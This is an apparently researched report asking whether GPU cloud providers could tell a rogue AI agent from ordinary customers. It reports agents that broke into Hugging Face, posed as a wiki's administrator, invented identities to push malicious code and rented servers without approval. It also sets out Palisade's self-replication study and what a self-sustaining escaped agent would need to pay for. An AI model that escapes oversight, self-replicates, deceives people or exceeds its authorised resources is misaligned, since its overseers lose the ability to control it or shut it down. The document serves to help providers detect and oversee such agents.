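# Can GPU cloud providers tell a rogue AI agent's inference from that of ordinary customers?

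## What would a rogue agent be doing on a rented GPU?

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, but it suits the arithmetic of AI models just as well. The GPUs that run large models are expensive, so many people rent them by the hour from a GPU cloud. A GPU cloud is any business that rents out GPUs, from the largest cloud companies to marketplaces where private owners offer their machines. Startups, researchers and hobbyists are typical customers.

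An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running programs, opening web pages and sending messages. AI safety researchers worry that such an agent could escape human control. It would then need a computer to run on, and it might rent one. Whether a GPU cloud provider could distinguish it from other customers depends first on what the agent would be doing with the machine.

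### One step of an agent

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers, which for the biggest models takes thousands of GPUs weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, and it takes far less hardware. Some developers keep their weights private and sell only access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. An agent that rented its own GPU would most likely run an open-weight model, since it could download the weights.

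A model on its own only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, similarly describes a working copy of an agent as a machine that serves a set of model weights and runs an agent script.

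An agent might be asked to find out tomorrow's weather in Leeds. The harness puts together a prompt containing the task, some standing instructions and a list of tools, including one that fetches web pages. Software on the machine splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token, repeating this until a special token marks the end of the output.

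In this case the output is a short piece of structured text that names the fetching tool and gives a web address. The harness recognises the format, requests the page and adds its contents to the end of the prompt. The model then runs on the longer prompt and outputs either an answer or another tool call.

A long job repeats this loop hundreds or thousands of times. The GPU sits idle during tool calls unless it is processing tokens for another copy of the agent. The harness doesn't need a GPU and can run on the same machine or on a cheap server elsewhere. The GPU performs the same kind of arithmetic whether the agent is dealing with the weather in Leeds, a company's bug reports, or its own hosting bill.

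An agent-scale workload is inference on one to eight GPUs in a single server, enough to run one agent or a few copies.

### Ways to rent a GPU

Providers sell GPU time in several forms, which differ in how much of the machine the customer controls.

| Form of rental | What the customer gets | Who sets up the model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole physical server | A machine with all its GPUs and no other customers on it | The customer, usually from the operating system up |
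| Virtual machine | A simulated computer on the provider's server, with one or more real GPUs attached | The customer, inside an operating system it controls |
| Container on a marketplace | An isolated package of software on somebody else's machine | The customer, while the owner keeps the underlying operating system |
| Serverless function | GPU time on demand, which the provider starts and stops with each burst of requests | The customer supplies code and model, and the provider runs them |
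| Managed model endpoint | Answers from a model, usually priced by the token | The provider |

One company may sell several of these. The marketplace Vast.ai, on its front page *Rent GPUs*, offers customers a GPU cloud, clusters and a serverless product, and lets hardware owners earn money by hosting. So the business that keeps a customer's account on a marketplace may not own the machine. The same page advertises AI agents as an ordinary use case, alongside audio transcription and graphics rendering.

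Anyone with a downloaded model can run it on any of these except a typical managed endpoint, where the provider runs its own copy of a model and the customer only sends prompts.

### Rogue agents so far

For a GPU cloud's purposes, a rogue agent is an AI agent that runs and acquires resources under no person's or organisation's control. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which rogue AI has escaped human control and is also pursuing its own goals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "rogue replication" without reference to goals: agents copy themselves, secure computing power, evade shutdown and keep running without the authorisation of any principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The definition used here also omits goals, because a provider can hardly establish a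 customer's ultimate goals but has at least some chance of establishing whether anyone is in charge.

News reports in 2026 used "rogue" much more loosely. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four kinds of event. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out is leaving the sandbox, the closed environment where a developer trains or tests an agent. Both have happened. Full escape would mean that the agent keeps running beyond the reach of the people who made it. Sourbut calls this hypothetical "but perhaps nearby", and puts the fourth kind, insider infiltration, in the same category.

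The known incidents fit that scheme. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody counts three major ones. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Other OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and some of them posed as its administrator. During a security test at AISI, an agent invented several human identities to persuade a real maintainer to accept malicious code for an open-source project. More developers are involved than these three cases suggest. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), names models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot.

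In a breakout, the agent's actions reach places they should not, but the model keeps running where it is being served, and whoever is serving it can turn it off. Сизов (2026), in *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень*, a report in Ukrainian on the cost of computing as a barrier to rogue agents, notes that engineers have so far contained the damage this way. If an agent ran its model on a GPU it had rented itself, the GPU cloud could still turn it off, but the developer could not.

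Moody objects to the word "rogue" because he considers it an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides the real issues. Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that the word lets companies such as OpenAI escape blame for agents that, as far as he can tell, nobody had restricted from hacking outside servers. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) made a similar point about an Anthropic case, where in his view the agents did just what people had told them to do. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, defended the word to Scientific American. He uses it to describe behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying malice. He doesn't accept that the system merely followed instructions, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology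 view of loss-of-control incidents*, use "loss of control" instead, which avoids some of this dispute.

The complaint about blame is strong for the 2026 incidents, because a known company or institute set each task, ran each test and can answer for the result. It is much weaker for an agent that nobody operates, since the lack of an operator is the whole problem. "Rogue" is a reasonable label for such an agent, as long as it implies nothing about what the agent wants.

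There appears to be no confirmed case of an escaped agent sustaining itself on computing power it had rented. Sourbut still listed full escape as hypothetical in October 2026, and in December Сизов treated self-sustaining rogue agents as a prospect, held back for now by the need to find and pay for computing power and to get past identity checks. Expectations have shifted since 2023, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged that agents able to replicate and support themselves were unlikely in the near future because models handled long, multi-step tasks badly. In Palisade Research's laboratory study *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), an open-weight model broke into vulnerable test servers and set up working copies of itself, including its weights and harness. According to Сизов, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed Palisade's test in 81%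 of attempts, against 6% for Claude Opus 4, a model less than a year older. Outside experts were calmer. One told Page, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that the threat is probably less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords.

People have built AI agents that pay their own way. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines such a system by four properties: it works without real-time human oversight, earns and spends enough to keep itself running without a fixed human sponsor, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and can adapt. The Spore.fun experiment, which began in 2024, comes close to meeting this definition. As *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes it, its agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to fund their running costs and produce successor agents; some lines survived and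 others died out. They run on hardware that keeps their keys inaccessible even to the people who deployed them, and according to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), no human can step in and stop them. In February 2026 a developer using the name Sigil announced the Automaton, an AI that "earns its existence", in a post that Bankless reproduced. Sigil's description of the project says that the Automaton "stops existing" if it cannot pay.

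People launched both projects on purpose, so neither is an escape. They matter because an agent can end up without an overseer in more than one way. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents", mentions that someone may deploy an agent intending it to persist, or that a service agent may leave its sandbox and copy itself. A Spore.fun agent that nobody can stop would count as rogue under the definition above, even if people launched it on purpose.

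### An agent with its own account

The difficult case for a GPU cloud is an agent that holds its own account, pays its bills and runs a model it has downloaded. Agents that use stolen credentials or hijacked machines are a separate case, and there are already reports of such attempts. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to take over and recruited other agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. According to Сизов, the AI company Perplexity disclosed in December that an autonomous hacking agent had spent two weeks trying and failing to steal the company's access to Amazon's model service.

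If a rogue agent used a stolen account, its activity might stand out against the owner's normal use, and the owner would have every reason to complain about unexplained charges. Security teams have long experience with stolen accounts. If the agent instead opened its own account and paid the bills, there would be no earlier behaviour to compare its activity with and no one to complain about the charges.

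### Three questions about one customer

A provider might want to know whether a machine is doing inference, whether an autonomous agent is behind the work, and whether anyone is responsible for that agent. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering yes to one doesn't answer the next.

Plenty of inference involves no agent, such as when a startup runs a customer-service chatbot or a researcher has a model label ten thousand documents overnight.

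An agent that rents servers may still have an owner. *Can't Afford an Expensive GPU?* (Pereira, 2026) describes how ordinary people can now rent GPUs through ChatGPT and Claude, so software may place the order for a lawful customer. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an agent assigned to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network, rented five large Amazon servers without human approval and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. (These servers had no GPUs, but the same could happen with GPUs.) Cross estimated that a server at $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Judged by its conduct alone, the agent was acquiring far more resources than its task needed. Yet it had an operator whom Amazon could bill. The operator appealed for donations to cover the cost, and Amazon cut the bill to $1,894.

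Responsibility can also lapse without any change in what the machine is doing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* deals with agents that trade or sell services, collect the income in their own wallets and buy their own computing power, while a human principal holds the owner keys and takes the surplus. If the principal dies, the agent may go on earning and paying as before, and the GPU would still run the same model on the same sort of prompts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* raises a corporate case in which an organisation believes it has shut its agents down, but some of them carry on. Their actions still trace back to that organisation, but no one there is overseeing them.

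Whether an agent is rogue depends only on which people or organisations are responsible for it, and GPU measurements can't show that. Telemetry, the routine measurements a provider takes of its hardware, such as power draw, memory use and utilisation, mostly helps show whether a machine is doing inference. Flow records, which log the endpoints, time and volume of a network connection but not its content, might hint that an agent is at work. To identify who is responsible, a provider has to use its account records and "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which test whether a customer is the person or company it claims to be.

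Any test built on this evidence will make mistakes, and four measures describe them. The base rate is the share of all customers who are rogue agents, and precision is the share of flagged customers who are. Sensitivity is the share of rogue agents that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of lawful customers that it flags. A provider can already estimate the false-positive rate by running a test on customers it knows to be lawful. Any figure for the other three rests on assumption or simulation, because there are no confirmed rogue agents to count or to try the test on.

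## How much hardware would an agent need to run itself?

A GPU works fastest on data in its own memory, so a rented machine normally has to hold the whole model in GPU memory, along with a record of the text the model has processed so far. Single GPUs on the rental market have from 24 GB to nearly 300 GB of memory, and software can split a large model across all the GPUs in a server. The amount of memory a model needs therefore determines which machine an agent would have to rent.

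### Memory for the weights

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Anyone can round them to 8 bits (one byte) or 4 bits (half a byte). This rounding, called quantisation, usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters need 64 GB at 16 bits and 16 GB at 4 bits. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so its weights would need 500 GB at 4 bits.

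Real files are a little larger than the calculation predicts. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) tried a 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model. The file was 16.8 GB rather than the calculated 13.5 GB, or about five bits per parameter, because quantisation software usually keeps some of the numbers at higher precision.

Many of the largest models are "mixtures of experts", which contain hundreds of separate blocks and use only a few of them for each token. This greatly reduces calculation, but the model must still keep every block in memory because it may use any of them for the next token.

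### Memory for the text so far

As a model processes a token, each of its attention layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model looks up again when it processes later tokens. The software keeps these lists so that the GPU doesn't have to recompute them for the whole text at every step. In a standard design, each token adds this many bytes to the store, known as the cache:

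2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are units that work in parallel within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each list. With 64 layers, 8 heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, the cache grows by 262,144 bytes per token, or about 26 GB for 100,000 tokens. That is more memory than the 4-bit weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up. Agents easily reach prompts of this length because the harness adds the result of every tool call to the prompt.

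Several copies of an agent on one machine can share a single set of weights, but each needs a cache for its own text.

### Three current models

Recent designs have much smaller caches than the standard formula gives. The model card (the developer's description of a model) for Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists 64 layers, but only 16 of them keep a growing cache. The other 48 keep a fixed-size summary. With 4 key-value heads of dimension 256, the cache takes 65,536 bytes per token, or 6.6 GB for 100,000 tokens. With the weights in a 4-bit file of about 17 GB, the total is between 23 and 24 GB. A 24 GB card would have almost no room left for working memory, so 32 GB is a more realistic minimum. At 16 bits the weights alone take about 56 GB, which requires an 80 or 96 GB card. The larger card would have space for the caches of about five copies.

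GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a mid-sized model by current standards. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* gives it 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 GB at 8 bits each or 377 GB at 4 bits. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, its cache stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per layer for each token, in place of separate keys and values. With 78 layers and 2 bytes per number, the cache needs 78 × 576 × 2 = 89,856 bytes per token, or about 9 GB for 100,000 tokens. Eight H100s, a common data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, hold 640 GB, which is enough for the 4-bit version but not the 8-bit one.

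Kimi K3 is far larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for any one token. Moonshot trained it to run with 4-bit weights, so the basic calculation gives 1.4 TB (1,400 GB). The model actually needs at least 1.5 TB, because every group of 32 weights has a shared scaling factor and some parts of the model stay at higher precision. The cache adds under 3 GB for 100,000 tokens. A server with eight B200 GPUs has about 1.4 TB of memory, which is slightly too little. One with eight of the newer B300s has a little over 2 TB, and the copy of the model card on Dell's download page lists a B300 server as the compatible machine. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, presumably for fast service to many users at once, since eight B300s can hold the model and a single agent's cache.

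### What the machines cost

GPU rental prices differ widely between sellers and from week to week. On 3 December 2026, the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed a 32 GB card on Vast.ai at $0.22 an hour. Overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* showed a typical hourly price of about $1.38 for a 96 GB workstation card in mid-November. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85 at the end of November.

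The table combines these prices with the memory figures, taking a month as 730 hours.

| Model and precision | Weights | Cache for 100,000 tokens | A rental that fits | Price per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 4-bit | 17 GB | 6.6 GB | One 32 GB card | $0.22 | $160 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 16-bit | 56 GB | 6.6 GB | One 96 GB card | $1.38 | $1,000 |
| GLM-5.2, 4-bit | 377 GB | 9 GB | Eight H100s | $22 to $28 | $16,000 to $20,600 |
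| GLM-5.2, 8-bit | 753 GB | 9 GB | Eight B200s | $76 | $55,600 |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 1,500 GB or more | 2.8 GB | Eight B300s | $87 | $63,400 |

These figures are rough. Eight of the 96 GB workstation cards could run the 4-bit GLM-5.2 for about $8,000 a month, if somebody offered all eight in one machine. Disk space and a small server for the harness would add a little to the bill. The customer also pays for the hours when the GPUs sit idle.

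All three models fit in a single server, so each counts as an agent-scale workload. But the most expensive setup listed costs about 400 times as much as the cheapest, and a limit on renting eight-GPU servers would not affect the smallest model.

### Could the smallest model keep itself going?

An agent can keep renting a $160-a-month machine only if its model can earn that much or obtain the money some other way. Developers publish test results that give some idea of how well each model works as an agent. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests models on command-line tasks, DeepSWE on long software tasks, and JobBench on tasks from professional work.

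| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2 | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| JobBench | 33.4 | 43.4 | – | 54.3 |

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with further training, so it needs the same memory. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* dates the release of its weights to 4 September 2026. GLM-5.3 scores level with Kimi K3 on the two software tests and, if it runs at 4 bits, costs roughly a quarter to a third as much per month.

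The models' scores differ much less than the prices of the machines needed to run them. Qwen3.8-27B comes within four points of GLM-5.2 on DeepSWE and runs on a machine that costs about a hundredth as much. The developers used different harnesses, so a gap of a few points means little. Qwen's scores are also for the full-precision weights, and a 4-bit version may do somewhat worse. Qwen3.8-27B also does well against Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest closed models at the start of 2026. Qwen reports that its model scored 61.7 to Opus's 53.4 on SWE-bench Pro, another software test, and 73.0 to 78.2 on Terminal-Bench.

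None of this measures whether an agent could support itself. It would have to find paid work, deliver it, collect the money and pay the hosting bill on time every month. Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, is perhaps the closest published test, and Qwen3.8-27B passes 20.4% of it at the first attempt. A freelancer who failed four jobs in five would soon run out of clients. But the 32 GB card costs only $5.28 a day, so one small paid job a day might cover it. Eight H100s cost at least $526 a day, and eight B300s about $2,080. It is not known whether a model of this size could cover even the smallest of these bills for months without help.

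### Palisade's replication test

Setting up a working copy on a new machine is a separate skill, which Palisade tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In each run, the agent had to break into a target server and install a copy there, and the run succeeded if that copy answered requests.

The largest open-weight model in the study, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, ran on two H100s. It refused the task in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47 (19%), or 7% of all runs. The smaller and newer Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of the single-GPU model in the table, did better on one 80 GB A100, an older data-centre GPU. It succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse (33%). According to the study, an A100 rents for $1 to $2 an hour, which comes to $730 to $1,460 a month.

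An agent that rented its machine would not need to break into anything, so the later steps of the test are the relevant ones. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the target in 28 runs, copied its weights there in 27 of those, and had a copy answering requests in 16. Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it copied Qwen's. It gained control in 35 runs and produced a working copy in 29. The researchers attribute most failures in these later steps to slow transfers and to agents running out of room in their prompts. Both problems look fixable with a better harness.

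In another test, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and copied itself from a server in Canada to one in the United States, from there to Finland and then to India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

The conditions were easy in several ways. The researchers built the targets themselves, with one simple weakness each and none of a company's usual defences, and gave the agent the target's address. Every target already had a suitable GPU and enough disk space, and somebody else was paying for it. The agents were also following their prompts, so the results measure their ability to replicate but not their inclination to do so. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests. For a GPU cloud, the useful finding is that a 27-billion-parameter model, once it controlled a fresh machine, could already install itself there more often than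 not. The experiment did not test whether an agent could open an account or earn the rent.

### The economic objection

Even if all of these numbers are right, there are reasons to doubt that a rogue agent would last. Running a model like Kimi K3 on rented hardware is a demanding engineering job, and it is expensive without economies of scale. The best open-weight models also keep getting bigger. A rogue agent is less able than an ordinary person to settle for a weaker model that does most of what they want, because it has to pay for its hosting with whatever money it can get. It competes for GPUs and paid work with companies, governments and criminals who have more money and can use the same models or better ones.

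On this view, a model's capability matters only relative to that of its rivals. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could probably have made its owner rich in 2011, when nobody else had anything like it. A business that relied on it today would lose its customers to competitors with current models.

A single agent would pay far more to run its own copy of Kimi K3 than to buy the same output from Moonshot. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without pausing would produce 180,000 tokens an hour, which Moonshot would sell for $2.70, plus perhaps a few dollars for processing the prompts. The eight B300s that the agent would need for its own copy cost $87 an hour. Moonshot can charge so much less because its GPUs work on many customers' requests at once. An agent could run more copies of itself to make better use of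 the server, but it would need enough paying work for all of them.

There is good evidence that capable models need less and less hardware to run. Qwen said in April 2026 that Qwen3.6-27B beat the team's previous open flagship on all major coding benchmarks. Willison found that the new model was a 55.6 GB download, compared with 807 GB for the old one. Qwen3.8-27B then raised the DeepSWE score from 13.3 to 42.2 without adding any parameters. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four months on average. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, so the public scores in the table above may somewhat overstate how capable these models are.

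Cheaper models don't fully answer the sceptic, because everyone else gets them too. If a $160 machine can do a certain kind of work, the price of that work will probably fall. But an agent that is only trying to keep running needs to cover a small bill, not beat its rivals, and a government with a large AI budget is unlikely to bid against it for a single 32 GB card. An agent could also get money without competing for work. The agents in the Spore.fun experiment issued tokens, and others might steal.

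The economic argument is strong against a rogue agent that runs Kimi K3 or tries to maintain a large fleet, but much weaker against a single agent on a cheap card. The more plausible rogue customer is therefore a small one, spending perhaps $160 to $1,000 a month to run a model that many lawful customers also use.

### If the weights were stolen

If an agent's developer keeps its weights private, as in some of the 2026 incidents, the agent would have to copy them out of the developer's systems, past whatever security protects them, and then find enough hardware to run them.

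Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so any figure is a guess. One informal estimate for a future frontier model is 5 TB at 4 bits, or ten trillion parameters. Eight servers with eight H100s each would barely hold the weights, and the cache would need additional memory. Those 64 GPUs would cost about $128,000 a month at the transaction price. Three B300 servers would provide more memory for about $190,000 a month. In either case, the servers would have to exchange data for every token, so poor connections between them would slow the model down.

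This goes well beyond an agent-scale workload, and it would make the customer much easier to notice. Any provider has far fewer customers renting dozens of linked data-centre GPUs than renting one, and more reason to know who each of them is. The developer would also have a strong motive to search for its missing weights, whereas nobody is looking for a copy of Qwen. Neither factor would help detection if the agent left its own weights behind. Palisade's researchers point out that a capable system might substitute a smaller model, and it would then need no more hardware than any other customer running that model.

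## How many lawful customers run the same kind of workload?

GPU clouds don't seem to publish how many of their customers run an open-weight model on a single server. They publish total numbers of developers or users, and sometimes revenue. Security researchers have also scanned the internet for model servers that their owners left open to the public. A rough estimate is possible from these figures, but it requires several guesses.

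### Customer counts

Vast.ai's numbers are the most useful because the company has given both a total and an active count. *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 people had signed up by March, but only a little over 14,000, or about 14%, were paying customers in a given month. The company uses the larger kind of number when it recruits GPU owners, advertising more than 120,000 developers, researchers and businesses "actively seeking GPU compute" in *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*.

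The 14% may not hold for other companies, because about 19,000 of Vast.ai's users had joined in February, and new users are more likely to be active than long-standing ones.

According to the same announcement, Vast.ai had nearly 20,000 GPUs on offer, so even if all of them were in use, the average paying customer would have had fewer than one and a half. Monthly revenue had just passed $1 million, or about $70 per paying customer. (Customers pay more than this if Vast.ai counts only its commission as revenue.) At December prices, $70 would rent a 32 GB card for about two weeks. Individual customers can differ a lot from these averages, and some spend only a few dollars, according to ProductLed. Still, renting one small GPU is clearly normal on this marketplace.

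Runpod, a larger company that also rents single GPUs, announced in June 2026 that more than a million developers were "building on the platform". This is probably a count of accounts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that 80% of developers who deploy something on Runpod come back to build more, but not what share of all Runpod's developers ever deploy anything.

Runpod's revenue provides a check on how many of its developers are active. The Next Web's *Runpod hits $1bn valuation as the AI compute crunch bites* puts annualised revenue at around $240 million, or $20 million a month. If all million developers were active, they would spend an average of $20 a month each. Most would spend much less, since some large companies spend millions of dollars a year (Runpod, 2026). If the average active customer spent $70 a month, as on Vast.ai, Runpod would have about 280,000 active customers. If 14% of its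 developers were active, it would have 140,000, spending an average of $143 a month each.

Other companies publish less. Lambda mentioned "tens of thousands of customers" in August 2026 without defining "customer". Together AI's services had been used by 450,000 developers and companies as of February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Together AI Raises $305 Million to Expand AI Cloud Service*. That total is cumulative and probably includes many people who only sent prompts to models that Together itself was running. In May 2026, Modal's chief executive gave SiliconANGLE a revenue figure of about $300 million a year, more than Runpod's.

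Modal also gets its computing power from 13 other infrastructure companies. The owner of a machine may therefore see Modal as its customer and know nothing about who is using the GPU.

These are a handful of companies in a crowded market. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, tracked 209 GPU clouds.

### Scans for open model servers

Ollama is free software that runs open-weight models and answers requests over a network. It requires no password by default. If its owner connects it to the internet without restricting access, anyone can list its models, and researchers have used this to count such servers.

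For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned for Ollama servers every day for a year, up to February 2026. They found 152,137 internet addresses in total, but only about 13,250 on an average day and 16,059 on the last. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Some of those servers were short-lived, and others may have changed address and been counted more than once, so the daily number is the better guide to how many are running.

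*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports a much steeper rise. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, listed 1,139 open Ollama servers in September 2025 and more than 25,000 in April 2026. Most of that growth probably comes from better indexing by Shodan, because Xu and colleagues' daily count stayed above 10,000 throughout their year. In the same article's test of 254 servers in the European Union, only 8 to 12% had a model loaded in memory at any given time, and the rest were idle.

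Many of these servers could not support a capable agent. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often has 135 million parameters and takes up 271 MB, so it would run on an ordinary processor. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a similar study with the scanning company Censys, found that models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, on 26% of hosts. It also identified about 5,000 capable servers that were online 87% of the time on average. Nearly half of all hosts it found offered tool calling, which an agent needs.

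These studies miss most self-hosting, since a competent owner puts a model server behind a firewall or a password. Xu and colleagues also checked only Ollama's usual network port, and Censys' earlier scan, *Ollama Drama*, found over a quarter of open Ollama servers on other ports. The studies also leave out server software other than Ollama. Runpod says that vLLM, a program designed to serve many requests at once, runs 40% of the language-model endpoints on its platform. TechStackups tallied an online discussion among hobbyists about local models for coding and found 19 people using llama.cpp and six using Ollama.

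The scans also count machines outside GPU clouds. SentinelLABS traced roughly a third to a half or more of the hosts it found to telephone and home internet networks, depending on how the hosts were classified. Download counts don't show where a model will run either, and they may include many downloads of the same file by one automated system.

### Four lawful customers

A startup that serves a chatbot keeps its model available day and night, because a user may write at any hour. The load rises when most users are awake. The startup might begin with one GPU and add more as it grows, or use a serverless product instead.

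A batch job is a large amount of work that no user is waiting for, such as summarising a million old support emails. The customer rents a machine, runs it near full load for hours or days, and then releases it.

Research workloads are more irregular. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) examined 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer. Of these, 85% used a single node of four GPUs, the smallest allocation available, and ran for about 55 minutes on average. Perlmutter isn't a rental cloud, it stops any job after 48 hours, and much of its work has nothing to do with language models. But short experiments on a few GPUs are surely common on rented machines too. Some researchers' workloads look even more like a rogue agent's because they study agents. Palisade's replication test, for example, was a lawful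 experiment.

The lawful workload closest to a rogue agent's is a personal agent that runs day and night. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* explains how to set one up with OpenClaw, an open-source harness. In one example, the user installs Ollama, downloads Qwen3.6-27B (one of the models in Palisade's test) and sets its context window to about 65,000 tokens. A hobbyist who follows this guide on a rented GPU could end up with the same model, server software and harness as a rogue agent.

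The table compares typical cases. Apart from the points above, the entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Customer | Hours of use | GPUs | Software | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup's chatbot | Day and night, busiest when users are awake | One to eight, or more with growth | Often vLLM | Qwen and others, sometimes with extra training |
| Batch job | Hours or days near full load, then none | One to eight | Often vLLM | The cheapest that does the task well |
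| Researcher's experiment | Minutes to days, at irregular times | One to eight | vLLM or the researcher's own code | Several, with frequent changes |
| Personal agent | Day and night, in bursts | Usually one | Ollama, llama.cpp or vLLM, plus a harness | Often Qwen, at 27 to 35 billion parameters |
| Rogue agent (hypothetical) | Day and night, in bursts | One to eight | Any of the above, plus a harness | Any open-weight model that fits |

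Hours of use might help a provider rule out most batch jobs and experiments. The chatbot would be harder to rule out, and nothing in the table distinguishes the personal agent from the rogue one.

### The spread of lawful agents

OpenClaw, an AI agent, appeared in November 2025. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it can manage its user's inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the web and act without waiting for a prompt. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, cites reports of about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet in late March 2026. That count would not include copies that their owners had set up securely.

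In the summer of 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation reported 4.5 million "new claws" a week, without defining a claw. If all of them lasted, there would be 18 million more each month, so the figure presumably includes many that people try once and abandon, or several per person. Companies are also adopting such agents. Microsoft has announced always-on agents built on OpenClaw's technology, each with its own identity. The corporate card company Ramp, which tracks business spending, lists Vast.ai under "Agent hosting".

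Most of these agents don't need a rented GPU, because the harness can send its prompts to a model that somebody else is running. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven such harnesses on one machine with no GPU. Using a model hosted by someone else is common even when the model is open-weight. OpenRouter is a service that passes prompts on to many model providers, and its *OpenClaw* page lists the models that OpenClaw users reach through it. The most popular model processed 6.29 trillion tokens for them in a month, and most of the top ten are open-weight.

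Some people host the model themselves anyway. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* recommends self-hosting to users who want privacy, full control and no bill from a model provider. NVIDIA offers a single command that installs OpenClaw with open models to run a private, always-on agent. Many of these users will already have a suitable computer at home or in the office, so only the rest would rent GPUs.

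No one appears to have published a measurement of how many OpenClaw agents use self-hosted models, or how many of those do so on rented GPUs. Even a very small share could matter. If one in a thousand of the 500,000 copies from March used a model on a rented GPU, there would be 500 such agents. If one in a hundred did, there would be 5,000.

The fact that a customer is running an autonomous agent is therefore no longer evidence that the agent is rogue. In 2023, a provider might reasonably have wondered about a rented GPU running an agent that planned tasks and called tools all night. By late 2026, there are installation guides for this setup, and some customers who follow them will leave their agents running unattended for days. A few may not know that they have an agent. Krebs on Security reports that an attack on the coding assistant Cline led to thousands of computers running OpenClaw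 without their owners' consent.

### An estimate

The estimate below is the number of lawful customers worldwide who run an agent-scale language-model workload in a given month. It excludes image and video generation workloads, and people who only send prompts to a provider's model.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Runpod customers | 50,000 | 140,000 | 250,000 |
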